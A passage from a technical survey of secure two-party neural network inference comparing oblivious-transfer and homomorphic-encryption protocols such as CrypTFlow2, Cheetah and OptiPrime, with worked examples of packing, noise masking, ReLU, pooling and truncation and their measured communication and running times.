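| 37-bit | Client | 75,776 | 171.8 MiB | 1.2 MiB | 0.01 MiB |
| 37-bit | Server | 75.9 million | 171.8 MiB | 1,157 MiB | 9.0 MiB |
| 2-bit weights, 17-bit sums | Client | 34,816 | 37.4 MiB | 0.5 MiB | Under 0.01 MiB |
| 2-bit weights, 17-bit sums | Server | 4.1 million | 8.1 MiB | 62.6 MiB | 0.5 MiB |

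With IKNP, swapping the roles would increase the low-bit layer's communication, because every weight would need its own OTs and their overhead. With silent OT, the total falls to 8.6 MiB, a twentieth of the 37-bit total. Silent OT matters for linear layers only when the messages are short, as they are here. The swap also makes the client, rather than the server, send most of the data.

In a convolution, the swap matters less for the overhead, because one OT per weight bit can serve every position of the filter at once. The main problem there is the number of multiplications, which Winograd's algorithm reduces. It computes four outputs of a 3-by-3 filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36. It also adds more additions, but these need no communication on shares. *CoPriv* (2023) combines Winograd's algorithm with changes to the network itself. According to the paper, earlier work mainly removes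 ReLUs, which leaves the traffic for convolution and truncation unchanged.

Winograd's algorithm partly offsets the savings from quantisation. It adds weights together before it multiplies, so 2-bit weights become wider, and wider weights take more OTs. *EQO* (2024) therefore optimises the two together. It builds on SIRNN, an OT library from the EzPC repository that supports several bit widths in one network. With 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, its convolutions sent 15.8 to 24.8 times less data than SIRNN's and 9.6 to 14.7 times less than CoPriv's. These ratios compare whole designs, so they do not isolate the gain from narrower numbers.

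Conversions between bit widths also add traffic. Networks such as ResNet add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and the parties must first bring the two sets of shares to the same width and scale. EQO's simpler protocol for this step cut its traffic by a factor of 2.7 on ResNet-18 and 5.6 on ResNet-32. These savings require retraining, because EQO trains its networks with low-bit numbers, so a team with a finished 37-bit model can't get the same result by changing only the protocol.

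Low-bit numbers also help HE. *HEQuant* (2024) reports 3.0 times less communication and 3.9 times lower latency than Cheetah on ImageNet, using quantised networks and a narrower bit width for the sums. Quantisation narrows the traffic gap between OT and HE but does not close it. Even with 2-bit weights and silent OT, the layer above takes 8.6 MiB of communication, while the HE protocols take 0.50 or 1.83 MiB for the same layer with full 37-bit numbers.

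## Matrix products and convolutions by homomorphic encryption

With HE, the server does not have to send the masked products that OT requires, but it has to compute much more. Most of the work on HE protocols since 2018 has gone into reducing this computation.

### What one layer sends

A whole layer uses the same exchange as the earlier example in which the server multiplied an encrypted share by 3, except that the server first adds its own share of the input to the ciphertext, which gives an encryption of the real input. The client encrypts its share and sends it to the server, which does the addition and multiplication and returns a masked result. The client decrypts this result as its share of the output, and the server keeps the negative of the mask as its own.

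The two messages contain only the encrypted inputs and outputs, so the number of multiplications doesn't affect the traffic. Huang and colleagues ran a layer shaped like ResNet50's first convolution on CrypTFlow2's HE backend, SCI-HE, with 7-by-7 and 3-by-3 filters. The larger filters need 118 million multiplications and the smaller ones 22 million, but both versions sent 76 MiB.

That is still far more than the unencrypted data would take. The layer's 150,528 inputs and 802,816 outputs come to about 4 MiB at 37 bits each, and encryption makes them 18 times larger.

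### Why ciphertexts are large

CrypTFlow2 uses the BFV encryption scheme, in which a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with N coefficients modulo a large number q. To encrypt a message modulo p, the client scales it up by q/p and adds a small random error, called noise. Decryption scales the number back down and rounds, which removes the noise.

Every homomorphic operation increases the noise, and decryption fails once the noise reaches q/(2p). Longer computations and wider numbers therefore need a larger q, and a larger q needs a larger N to stay secure. Juvekar and colleagues used 20-bit numbers in Gazelle, with N = 2,048 and a 60-bit q, so a ciphertext took 30 KiB. For the 37-bit numbers in Huang and colleagues' tests, SCI-HE mostly used N = 8,192 and a 180-bit q, so a ciphertext took 360 KiB.

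Once the computation is over, the ciphertext no longer needs room for noise to grow, so the server can shrink it before returning it by converting it to a smaller modulus q. This is called modulus switching. Rathee and colleagues added it to Delphi's code, and together with their other changes it reduced the traffic for ResNet50's first convolution from 204 to 76 MiB.

### Packing and rotations

With one number in each of BFV's slots, a single homomorphic multiplication multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers. A matrix product also requires adding numbers in different slots, so the server needs rotations, which shift the values inside a ciphertext.

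Suppose the weights are (1 2; 3 4) and the encrypted input is (5, 6), so the product is (17, 39). The obvious method takes one row at a time. The server multiplies (1, 2) by (5, 6) slot by slot to get (5, 12), rotates this to (12, 5), and adds the two to get 17 in every slot. The second row gives 39 in the same way. Together, the two rows take two rotations and produce two ciphertexts with one useful number each.

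Halevi and Shoup's diagonal method arranges the weights by diagonal instead. The server multiplies the main diagonal, (1, 4), by (5, 6) to get (5, 24). It then rotates the input to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), so the whole answer is in one ciphertext after a single rotation.

Rotations matter so much because they are slow. Juvekar and colleagues measured 5 microseconds for an addition, 10 for a multiplication and 268 for a rotation on a 2.9 GHz processor. If the server rotates the same ciphertext several times, it can do most of the work once, in 231 microseconds, and each rotation then takes 35 more. This technique, called hoisting, helps the diagonal method because all its rotations apply to the input.

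The diagonal method needs one rotation per input, which is wasteful when a layer has many inputs and few outputs. Gazelle therefore uses a hybrid method that wraps the diagonals around the wide matrix, so that the result contains several partial sums for each output, and then adds these partial sums with a few ordinary rotations. The counts below are for a matrix with 128 outputs and 1,024 inputs and ciphertexts with 2,048 slots.

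| Method | Full rotations | Hoisted rotations | Multiplications | Ciphertexts returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 1,280 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 63 | 64 | 1 |

At 268 microseconds each, the rotations of the row-by-row method would take about a third of a second, while Gazelle's hybrid took about 16 milliseconds for the whole product. The server could also pack the 128 results of the row-by-row method into one ciphertext, but this requires a second multiplication. The extra noise would usually push q beyond 64 bits, and arithmetic on numbers wider than a machine word is much slower.

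### Convolutions in slots

To apply a 3-by-3 filter, the server makes eight shifted copies of the encrypted image. It multiplies the original and each copy by one of the nine weights and adds the results, so each slot holds the weighted sum of a pixel's neighbourhood. Where a shift wraps a pixel round to the wrong edge of the image, the server multiplies by zero instead.

Real layers have many channels, which makes this more complicated. A layer might have 256 input channels and 256 output channels of 14 by 14 values. If each channel takes up 256 slots, a ciphertext with 8,192 slots holds 32 channels, and the whole input fits in eight ciphertexts. Every output channel depends on every input channel, so the server must compute 65,536 small convolutions. At 32 per ciphertext, these produce 2,048 intermediate ciphertexts, which the server must add up into eight.

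Most of these intermediate ciphertexts have their channels in the wrong order, so the server can't add them directly. Juvekar and colleagues proposed two solutions. The server can rotate the inputs before the convolutions, which takes about 2,300 hoisted rotations here, or rotate the intermediate results, which takes about 2,000 full rotations plus a few hoisted ones for the filter itself.

Rathee and colleagues noticed that many of the intermediate ciphertexts are misaligned by the same amount. In this layer, each output ciphertext is the sum of 256 intermediate ones, which form 32 sets of eight, each with a single offset. The server can add up each set and rotate only the sum, which reduces the full rotations from about 2,000 to about 250. In general, the number falls by a factor equal to the number of input channels divided by the number of channels per ciphertext, so the saving is largest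 in deep layers with many small channels. By their calculation, this method beats rotating the inputs whenever the filter area times the number of input channels exceeds the number of output channels, as it does in most layers.

### Coefficients instead of slots

Cheetah needs no rotations because it puts the numbers directly into the coefficients of polynomials, and multiplying two polynomials already adds up products of their coefficients. For example, the coefficient of X² in the result is the sum of the products of all pairs of coefficients whose powers add up to 2. If one list of numbers is in reverse order, one of these sums is an entry of the matrix product.

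Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the weights (1 2 3; 4 5 6) and the input (7, 8, 9), with N = 8 and arithmetic modulo 32. The server reverses each row of weights and writes the rows one after the other, and the client writes its input in the original order.

| Power of X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
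| Product modulo 32 | 21 | 6 | **18** | 4 | 28 | **26** | 13 | 4 |

One polynomial multiplication produces both outputs. The coefficient of X² is 3 × 9 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 7 = 50, which is 18 modulo 32, and the coefficient of X⁵ is 6 × 9 + 5 × 8 + 4 × 7 = 122, which is 26 modulo 32.

The other six coefficients are by-products, and the client must not see them. The first one, 21, is 3 × 7, so a client that knew its input was 7 could work out the weight 3. The server therefore extracts only the coefficients that the client needs, each as a smaller ciphertext containing one number. Ciphertexts extracted from the same polynomial share one long component, which the server sends only once. The server also leaves out low-order bits that don't affect decryption, which reduces the data it sends by 16% to 25%.

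Convolutions work in the same way. If a filter (1, 2) slides over the values (5, 6, 7), the outputs are 17 and 20. The product of 2 + X and 5 + 6X + 7X² is 10 + 17X + 20X² + 7X³, which has the two outputs as the coefficients of X and X². A larger filter only puts more nonzero coefficients into the same polynomial, so the number of homomorphic multiplications doesn't depend on the filter size, whereas in the slot methods it grows with the filter's area. If an image is too big for one polynomial, the client cuts it into overlapping blocks so that each filter position fits within a single block.

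For the layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14, *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts 36,864 multiplications and 2,288 rotations with Gazelle's method. Cheetah takes 2,048 multiplications and no rotations.

Coefficient encoding also works with shares modulo a power of two, which keeps the ReLU protocols efficient. Slot-based HE could use such shares too, but only with a much wider modulus inside the encryption, which Huang and colleagues estimate would increase the HE overhead about fourfold. Cheetah's ciphertexts are also smaller because it avoids rotations. Fast rotations need an extra prime in the modulus, which weakens the encryption unless N grows. Cheetah can therefore use N = 4,096 and a 105-bit q, and a full ciphertext takes 105 KiB instead of 360 KiB.

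### Measured times for single layers

Huang and colleagues compared the two systems layer by layer on Alibaba Cloud machines with 2.7 GHz processors, using a single thread. The LAN had a bandwidth of 384 megabytes per second and a round-trip time of 0.3 milliseconds, and the WAN had 44 megabytes per second and 40 milliseconds. The times include data transfer but not one-time key generation.

| Layer | System | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
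|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50's first convolution, 7 × 7 filters | SCI-HE | 25.52 s | 27.28 s | 76.02 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 1.30 s | 2.11 s | 49.62 MiB |
| The same with 3 × 3 filters | SCI-HE | 7.06 s | 8.78 s | 76.02 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 1.33 s | 2.16 s | 49.62 MiB |
| 1 × 1 convolution, 56 × 56 image, 256 to 64 channels | SCI-HE | 7.41 s | 8.51 s | 52.02 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 0.70 s | 0.99 s | 17.07 MiB |
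| Fully connected, 2,048 to 1,001 | SCI-HE | 1.533 s | 1.587 s | 0.50 MiB |
| | Cheetah | 0.111 s | 0.171 s | 1.83 MiB |

On the LAN, Cheetah was 20 times faster than SCI-HE on the first convolution. Cheetah took the same time for both filter sizes, as expected from the multiplication count, while SCI-HE took 3.6 times as long with the larger filters. The image size also put SCI-HE at a disadvantage in this layer, because its convolution code needs the output image to fit in half the slots. The output image has 12,544 positions, which requires N = 32,768.

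Huang and colleagues wrote Cheetah, but they tried to make the comparison fair. They updated SCI-HE to the latest version of its encryption library and enabled the same vector instructions that Cheetah used, so outdated software doesn't explain the gap. However, running on a single thread makes computation look more important than it would be on a server with many cores.

The fully connected layer is the only case where Cheetah sends more data than SCI-HE. In SCI-HE, the 2,048 inputs fit in the slots of one ciphertext, and so do the 1,001 outputs. In Cheetah, the number of inputs times the number of outputs that one multiplication handles can't exceed N, so the parties must cut the matrix into blocks. With blocks of 64 by 64, for example, the client would send 32 ciphertexts and the server would return results from 16. Cheetah sends 1.33 MiB more but saves 1.4 seconds of computation, so SCI-HE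 would be faster on this layer only if the link were slower than about 1 megabyte per second.

Sending the 10.7 GiB that the OT backend needs for the first convolution would take nearly 30 seconds on this LAN, not counting computation. The older HE code, SCI-HE, takes 25.5 seconds on one thread, so neither approach was clearly faster on a fast link. Cheetah takes 1.3 seconds, and OT would need a link more than twenty times as fast to compete with it on this layer.

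Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by a fixed factor and adds a constant, is also a linear layer. Cheetah's protocol for it took 0.22 seconds for 64 channels of 56 by 56, compared with 0.28 seconds for SCI-HE. However, if the layer comes straight after a convolution, the server, which knows both sets of weights, can multiply them together in advance and then add the constants to its own share without encryption. This also saves a truncation, because the numbers go through one multiplication instead of two.

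### How noise can reveal the weights

The client holds the decryption key, so it can compute the noise in the result as well as the rounded answer. The client chose the original noise when it encrypted its share, and the server's multiplications made that noise depend on the weights. Comparing the original and final noise could tell the client something about the weights, even though the answer itself is masked.

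An ordinary mask on the message doesn't hide the noise. Suppose p = 32 and q = 3,200, so each unit of the message becomes 100. If the result is 18 and its noise is 7, the client sees 1,807 on decryption. If the server adds a mask of 12 to the message, the client sees 3,007 instead. The mask hides the 18 but leaves the 7 visible in the last digits.

The standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds random noise far larger than any the computation can produce. The added noise uses up part of the gap between p and q, so noise flooding tends to need larger ciphertexts.

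Huang and colleagues use a mask that covers the whole range of q. Suppose the server picks 1,234, which isn't a multiple of 100. The client sees 1,807 + 1,234 = 3,041, which is equally likely to be any number below 3,200, whatever the noise was. It rounds this to 30. The server rounds its mask to 12 and keeps −12, or 20 modulo 32. The shares add up to 50, which is 18 modulo 32, the correct result. The same random number hides the noise and splits the result into shares, so the server doesn't have to send any more data.

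However, the rounding can be off by one. With a mask of 1,247, the client would see 3,054 and round it to 31, while the server would still round its mask to 12, giving 19. The chance of this error is the noise times p/q, or 7% in the example. In Cheetah's real parameters, q is 2^68 times as large as p, so errors are rare unless the noise is enormous. An error of one does little harm when the parties are about to truncate the number. But the trick doesn't work with slots, because converting coefficients back to slots spreads a small error in one coefficient over all the slots and makes it large.

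### Hiding the shape of a layer

In the OT backend, the client has to know the filter size and stride, because it takes part in one set of transfers for every value under the filter at every position and must arrange its share of the image to match. In SCI-HE, the client only encrypts an input and decrypts an output, so Rathee and colleagues can claim that the protocol hides filter sizes, strides and layer types from it.

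Both filter sizes above need the same 76.02 MiB, which fits this claim. The running times don't fit it, because a client who waits 25 seconds rather than 7 can guess that the filters are large. A server that wants to hide the filter size would also have to hide its running time, for example by always taking as long as the slowest filter.

The packing method also affects what the client learns about the network's architecture. Gazelle's simplest convolution pads the image with a border of zeros whose width depends on the filter, so the client learns the filter size. Its tighter packing avoids the border and the leak. Cheetah treats both the filter size and the stride as public, because its client needs the filter size to cut the image into overlapping blocks and the stride determines which coefficients the server returns. This reveals nothing new about a standard network such as ResNet50,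 whose filters anyone can look up. It could matter to a company that considers its architecture a trade secret, which would have to use the slower slot-based method.

### Accelerators

Special hardware should help HE more than OT because computation is HE's main weakness. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, to the server in Cheetah. Individual HE operations became far faster, but ResNet50 inference as a whole became only 1.37 times faster. Sending ciphertexts, especially those the server returned, now took most of the time.

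Most of the coefficients in the ciphertexts Cheetah returns are unused. In the layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14, Yu and colleagues count eight ciphertexts going to the server and 256 coming back, with N = 8,192. The 256 polynomials have about 2.1 million coefficients, but the layer has 50,176 outputs, so about 2.4% of the coefficients are useful. The rest are by-products, like the 21 in the toy example.

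OptiPrime, a system proposed by Yu and colleagues, removes the by-products and packs the useful coefficients together. It places the useful coefficients at regular intervals, such as every 32nd position. The server then cancels the rest using automorphisms, the operation that underlies rotations. One automorphism flips the sign of every odd power of X, so 5 + 6X + 7X² + 8X³ becomes 5 − 6X + 7X² − 8X³. Adding the two polynomials gives 10 + 14X², which has no odd powers. Four more such steps leave only every 32nd coefficient. The server can then shift 32 of these polynomials by different amounts and add them into one full ciphertext.

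| Method | Multiplications | Automorphisms | Ciphertexts sent to server | Ciphertexts returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2,048 | 0 | 8 | 256 |
| OptiPrime's encoding alone | 2,048 | 1,280 | 8 | 8 |
| OptiPrime's encoding, reorganised | 2,048 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The reorganised version applies the automorphisms to the few input ciphertexts instead of the many results, and builds most of these automorphisms by combining a few small steps with a few large ones. The weights must be transformed too, but the server knows them and can do this in advance. OptiPrime therefore uses a small number of automorphisms, which Cheetah had eliminated, and still works modulo a power of two.

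This means the server has to store many more weight polynomials, and the chip spends its time fetching them from memory. The polynomials are over 99% zeros before the server prepares them for multiplication. Yu and colleagues added a small decompression circuit and changed the order of the computation, which together cut memory traffic to between 3% and 21% of its previous level.

Yu and colleagues tested OptiPrime with 16 processor threads and the same LAN and WAN bandwidths and round-trip times as Huang and colleagues. They added the improvements to Cheetah one at a time on several image networks. The accelerator alone gave a speedup of 1.7 to 2.4 on the LAN and 1.2 to 1.7 on the WAN. The new encoding then gave a further speedup of up to 3.3 on the WAN, the largest gain of any step, but only 1.0 to 1.6 on the LAN, where the extra computation offset part of the benefit. The reorganisation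 and the two memory improvements each added 1% to 28%.

The full system took 14.6 seconds on ResNet-50 and 2.9 seconds on ResNet-18. Both networks used 8-bit weights and activations, which let Yu and colleagues work modulo 2^21 rather than 2^37. The times therefore aren't directly comparable with those of older systems that used wider numbers. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was 75.93%, compared with 76.14% for the original network.

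OptiPrime's advantage over Cheetah depends on the layer. For small images, OptiPrime sent up to 32 times less data, but for large ones only about 1.5 times less, because a large image fills more of Cheetah's coefficients. The advantage also depends on bandwidth, but OptiPrime still ran ResNet50 2.04 to 6.69 times faster than Cheetah at 10 megabytes to 1 gigabyte per second, with both running on the accelerator. The amount of data sent matters even more on faster hardware. Yu and colleagues simulated ARK, a proposed HE chip with a much larger on-chip memory, and found that the new encoding alone cut ResNet times roughly in half on the LAN and to about a quarter on the WAN.

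Graphics processors also speed up HE and shift the bottleneck elsewhere. With HE on a graphics processor, Lin and colleagues found that producing OTs took more than half of the running time, while Yu and colleagues found that the linear layers still took the larger part because of the ciphertexts. These results don't contradict each other, since they come from different hardware and protocols. Before buying an accelerator for HE, a team should measure how much of its running time is HE computation, since the accelerator can't reduce the rest.

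## ReLU, pooling and truncation in both backends

Both CrypTFlow2 backends use OT for ReLU, pooling and truncation. The HE backend is a hybrid that uses encryption only for the linear layers. The choice of backend still affects the other operations, because the HE version secret-shares numbers modulo a prime and the OT version modulo a power of two. With either modulus, most of the work is comparing a number known only to the client with one known only to the server.

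### Comparing two private numbers

Suppose the server holds 9 and the client holds 11, and they want to compute whether the server's number is smaller. Neither may see the answer, because in neural network inference it would reveal the sign of a secret value. So each party gets one random-looking bit, and the XOR of the two bits is 1 if the server's number is smaller.

Rathee and colleagues compare two numbers by splitting each into blocks. Suppose the server holds 9 (1001 in binary) and the client holds 11 (1011). With 2-bit blocks, the server's high and low blocks are 2 and 1, and the client's are 2 and 3. The server's number is smaller if its high block is smaller, or if the high blocks are equal and its low block is smaller.

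The parties test each of these conditions with a 1-out-of-4 OT. The server draws a random bit and prepares one message for each possible value of the client's block. Each message is the random bit, flipped if the condition holds for that value. The client receives the message that matches its block.

| Condition | Server's random bit | Messages for blocks 0, 1, 2, 3 | Client's block | Client receives | XOR of the two bits |
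|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 < client's low block | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 < client's high block | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 = client's high block | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 0 XOR (1 AND 1) = 1, so 9 is less than 11. The parties can use XOR instead of OR because a block can't be both smaller than another and equal to it.

Each party can compute the XOR on its own shares, but the AND requires communication. To compute x AND y, the parties first use OT to create shares of two random bits, a and b, and of a AND b. They then reveal x XOR a and y XOR b to each other. These two bits leak nothing about x and y, but they let each party compute its share of the result locally. Both parties send at the same time, so an AND takes one round.

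CrypTFlow2 splits numbers into 4-bit blocks, so a 32-bit number has eight. The parties compare all eight pairs of blocks at once, then merge neighbouring results in a tree, from eight to four to two to one. The OTs take two rounds and the three levels of the tree take one each, for a total of five rounds.

Larger blocks make the tree smaller, but the sender has to encrypt a message for every possible block value. With 7-bit blocks, a 32-bit comparison takes 2,930 bits of communication, the minimum for this protocol. With 4-bit blocks it takes 3,844 bits, about 30% more, but needs roughly a third of the computation. Rathee and colleagues found that 4-bit blocks were faster on both their LAN and their WAN.

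### From a comparison to a ReLU

Modulo a power of two, the top bit of a number gives its sign. Each party holds only a share of the number, so together they must compute the top bit of the shares' sum. In the earlier example modulo 256, the client's share of 25 was 200 and the server's was 81. Their top bits are 1 and 0, and their remaining seven bits are 72 and 81. The top bit of the sum is the XOR of the two top bits and the carry from the lower bits.

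The carry is 1 if 72 + 81 is more than 127, or equivalently if 127 − 72 = 55 is less than 81. The client can compute 55 alone and the server knows 81, so this is a comparison of two private numbers. Since 55 is less than 81, the carry is 1. The sign bit is then 1 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 0, so the number is not negative.

The parties now hold shares of a bit that says whether to keep the value or replace it with zero. They multiply the value by this bit with two OTs, one in each direction. In the first, the client draws a random number r and offers the messages −r and 200 − r, in an order that depends on its own share of the bit. The server chooses with its share and gets 200 − r if the value is kept, or −r if not. In the second, they swap roles and do the same with the server's 81. Each party then adds its results from the two OTs, which gives them new shares of either 25 or 0.

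These two OTs run in parallel and take two rounds, so a ReLU takes seven rounds. For 32-bit numbers and 7-bit blocks, the comparison requires 2,914 bits of communication and the multiplication 384, for a total of 3,298.

| Protocol for a 32-bit ReLU | Modulus | Communication | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | Power of two | 32,256 bits | 2 |
| CrypTFlow2 | Power of two | 3,298 bits | 7 |
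| Garbled circuits | Prime | 72,960 bits | 2 |
| CrypTFlow2 | Prime | 5,288 bits | 9 |

### What the prime modulus adds

Modulo a prime, no single bit gives the sign, so the parties have to find which range the sum of their shares falls in. With the prime 257, for example, numbers from 0 to 128 represent non-negative values and the rest represent negative ones. The two shares add up to a number between 0 and 512, and the value is non-negative if this sum is between 0 and 128 or between 257 and 385. Shares of 200 and 82 add up to 282, so the value is 282 − 257 = 25. Shares of 200 and 50 add up to 250, so the value is 250 − 257 = −7.

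Checking this directly takes three comparisons, with 128, 256 and 385. Rathee and colleagues noticed that one of them is always unnecessary. A party whose share is 200 knows that the sum exceeds 128, and a party whose share is 128 or less knows that the sum can't exceed 385. The parties therefore run only two comparisons, and the party that skips one doesn't have to tell the other which it skipped. They can also arrange the numbers so that the receiver's input is the same in both comparisons, which lets one set of OTs be used for both. The two comparisons together take about 1.5 times as much communication as one. Combining the results takes one more OT and two more rounds.

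Rathee and colleagues timed the ReLU layers of three ImageNet networks separately from the rest of each network, using the 4-bit blocks in their code.

| Network | ReLUs | Modulus | Data sent | LAN | WAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 2.0 million | Power of two | 1.15 GiB | 3.5 s | 33.3 s |
| | | Prime | 1.77 GiB | 5.6 s | 50.4 s |
| ResNet50 | 9.0 million | Power of two | 5.23 GiB | 16.4 s | 69.4 s |
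| | | Prime | 8.55 GiB | 28.0 s | 124.0 s |
| DenseNet121 | 15.1 million | Power of two | 8.21 GiB | 24.8 s | 118.7 s |
| | | Prime | 12.64 GiB | 41.9 s | 256.0 s |

The prime modulus increased ReLU traffic by 54% for the two networks with 32-bit numbers and by 63% for ResNet50. For ResNet50, the HE backend therefore sends 3.3 GiB more than the OT backend for ReLUs. HE reduces traffic by much more than that on linear layers, where the first convolution alone accounts for more than 10 GiB. On a LAN, where OT's extra traffic matters less, the 12 seconds that the prime modulus adds can affect which backend is faster.

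### Garbled circuits as the alternative

Earlier two-party systems such as MiniONN, Gazelle and Delphi used garbled circuits for ReLU. The party that receives the encrypted circuit evaluates it with keys that match its own input bits. The exchange takes two rounds regardless of circuit depth, but every gate adds to the data sent. For a 32-bit ReLU modulo a power of two, garbled circuits require about ten times as much communication as CrypTFlow2's protocol.

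Garbled circuits are still faster for small layers on high-latency links. On the WAN that Rathee and colleagues used, each round takes 40 milliseconds. Not counting computation, a layer with 128 ReLUs would take about 280 milliseconds with CrypTFlow2's protocol, nearly all of it latency, and about 93 milliseconds with garbled circuits. Garbled circuits need five fewer rounds, which saves 200 milliseconds, but they send about 3.6 kB more per ReLU. The link could carry 8 MB in 200 milliseconds, so by this arithmetic garbled circuits are faster only for layers with fewer than about 2,200 ReLUs.

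The ReLU layers in the three ImageNet networks have between roughly 8,000 and a million values. For layers of that size, Rathee and colleagues found that CrypTFlow2's protocol was 2 to 25 times faster than garbled circuits, with the largest gains on the WAN. On the WAN, ResNet50's ReLUs modulo a prime took 43 minutes with garbled circuits and about two minutes with CrypTFlow2's protocol.

Delphi does much of the garbled-circuit work offline, which could change the comparison for a waiting client. Rathee and colleagues therefore also compared online times on a LAN. The nonlinear layers of MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network took 3.97 seconds online with Delphi and 0.32 seconds with their protocols. The total time for these layers was 30.2 seconds with Delphi and 1.0 second, including exact truncation, with their protocols.

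### Pooling

The larger of two numbers x and y is y plus the ReLU of x − y, so a max pooling layer uses the same protocol as a ReLU. Rathee and colleagues find the maximum of a window by comparing its values one after another. A 3-by-3 window takes eight steps of nine rounds each modulo a prime, for a total of 72 rounds, or about 2.9 seconds on their WAN, regardless of the number of windows.

The parties could instead compare the values in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This takes the same eight comparisons per window but only four steps, so the wait falls to about 1.4 seconds. The tournament saves far more time when a network ends by choosing the largest of 1,000 class scores. On the same link, the parties would wait six minutes if they made the 999 comparisons one after another, but less than four seconds with a tournament, which has ten steps.

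Average pooling doesn't require comparing the values themselves. The parties add the shares in each window locally, then divide by the number of values. If that number isn't a power of two, they need a general division protocol. For a window of 49 values, this protocol requires 5,570 bits of communication with shares modulo a power of two and 7,796 with shares modulo a prime. Garbled circuits require more than 300,000 in either case. Average pooling adds little to the total because it needs few divisions. ResNet50 has only 2,048, which took 0.1 seconds on the LAN.

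### Exact truncation

The parties can try to truncate a shared number by each dividing their own share. Suppose they want to divide 25 by 8 and round down, which gives 3, and they treat shares of 128 or more as negative numbers, so 200 stands for −56. Whether dividing the shares separately gives 3 depends on how 25 was randomly split.

| Client's and server's shares of 25 | Shares divided by 8, rounded down | Sum | Carry from the low three bits | Wrap correction | Result |
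|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 81 | −7 and 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 and 15 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 140 and 141 | −15 and −15 | −30 | 1 | 32 | 3 |

When the local method divides 25 by 8 in a number system with 256 values, shares of 10 and 15 give 2 instead of 3, because rounding each share down loses the carry from the low bits. Shares of 140 and 141 also represent 25, but both parties read their shares as negative, and the result is wrong by 33.

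Rathee and colleagues correct both errors. The parties find the carry with a short comparison of the low bits of their shares. The wrap correction depends on the sign of the secret number and the top bits of both shares, so the parties run the same sign test as in a ReLU and then one more OT. For a 32-bit number and a scale of 12, truncation takes 4,310 bits of communication, compared with 24,064 for garbled circuits. Even at 4,310 bits, truncation takes more communication than the ReLU, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it accounts for more than half of CrypTFlow2's communication overhead.

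Truncation modulo a prime needs extra corrections, because a prime isn't divisible by a power of two and each wrap leaves a remainder. In general, the parties need three small comparisons, whereas truncation modulo a power of two needs only one, to find the carry. The HE backend needs only two, because slot packing requires primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by any power of two up to 2^14, and no network in the tests used a scale above 12.

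### Local truncation and its rare large errors

Many earlier systems, including SecureML and Delphi, used a version of the local method and accepted the errors. Huang and colleagues put the chance of an error in the last digit at one half. Large errors are rare if the value is small compared with the modulus. In the example, 26 of the 256 equally likely splits of 25, or about one in ten, need the wrap correction. The chance of a large error is about the size of the value divided by the modulus, so each extra bit in the modulus halves it.

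Huang and colleagues estimate that truncating one of Delphi's 41-bit numbers causes a large error about once in 500,000 times. ResNet50's first convolution has about 800,000 values to truncate, and they calculate a 78% chance of at least one large error in that layer. At the same rate, ResNet50's nine million ReLU inputs would produce about 17 large errors in every inference. Delphi's own tests used CIFAR networks with far fewer values, so its good accuracy there does not show that the method would work for ImageNet.

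The original CrypTFlow used 64-bit numbers to make large errors rarer, but wider numbers increase the traffic of every comparison and of the OT backend's linear layers.

### Tolerating an error of one

Huang and colleagues' Cheetah protocol corrects the wrap, which would otherwise ruin the prediction, but not the carry from the low bits. The result can therefore be off by one in its last bit, an error of 1/4,096 at a scale of 12.

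They also simplified truncation after a ReLU, when both parties know that the value isn't negative. A non-negative number is less than half the modulus, so its shares wrap around exactly when at least one of them has a top bit of 1. Each party knows the top bit of its own share, so a single OT with one-bit messages can compute the OR of the two bits, which replaces the comparison. Huang and colleagues' formulas give the following costs for a 37-bit number and a scale of 12.

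| Truncation protocol | Communication |
|---|---|
| Exact, CrypTFlow2's OT | At most 7,399 bits |
| Exact, silent OT | At most 724 bits |
| Off by at most one, silent OT | 481 bits |
| Off by at most one, silent OT, sign known | 16 bits |

Silent OT alone gives a tenfold saving. Tolerating an error in the last digit saves another third, and knowing the sign then saves a factor of 30. A team that required exact results could therefore get most of the improvement, but exact truncation after a ReLU would still need the short comparison of the low bits.

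To test the effect on predictions, Huang and colleagues ran SqueezeNet on about 1,000 ImageNet pictures with Cheetah and with CrypTFlow2's HE backend. The two labels matched for every picture, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 0.3%. The evidence for ResNet50 is thinner, because they show only that the ten largest outputs were almost the same.

An approximate protocol also makes errors harder to trace. The last digits of Cheetah's output depend on the random shares, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different scores, whereas CrypTFlow2 always reproduces the fixed-point result.

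### Comparisons with silent OT

The OTs in a comparison carry messages of one or two bits, so nearly all of CrypTFlow2's traffic is overhead from OT extension. An OT with sixteen 2-bit messages, used for a 4-bit block, takes 288 bits of communication with CrypTFlow2's method and 36 with silent OT. The random bits for each AND took 136 to 144 bits of communication in CrypTFlow2 and take almost none with silent OT.

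Blocks are still useful with silent OT. Huang and colleagues calculate that comparing two ℓ-bit numbers takes less than 16ℓ bits of communication if the parties split the numbers into single bits, and less than 11ℓ with 4-bit blocks. They measured the change on 65,536 operations with a single thread, on the same LAN and WAN as their layer tests.

| 65,536 operations | System | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
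|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | CrypTFlow2 | 572 ms | 1,680 ms | 31.56 MiB |
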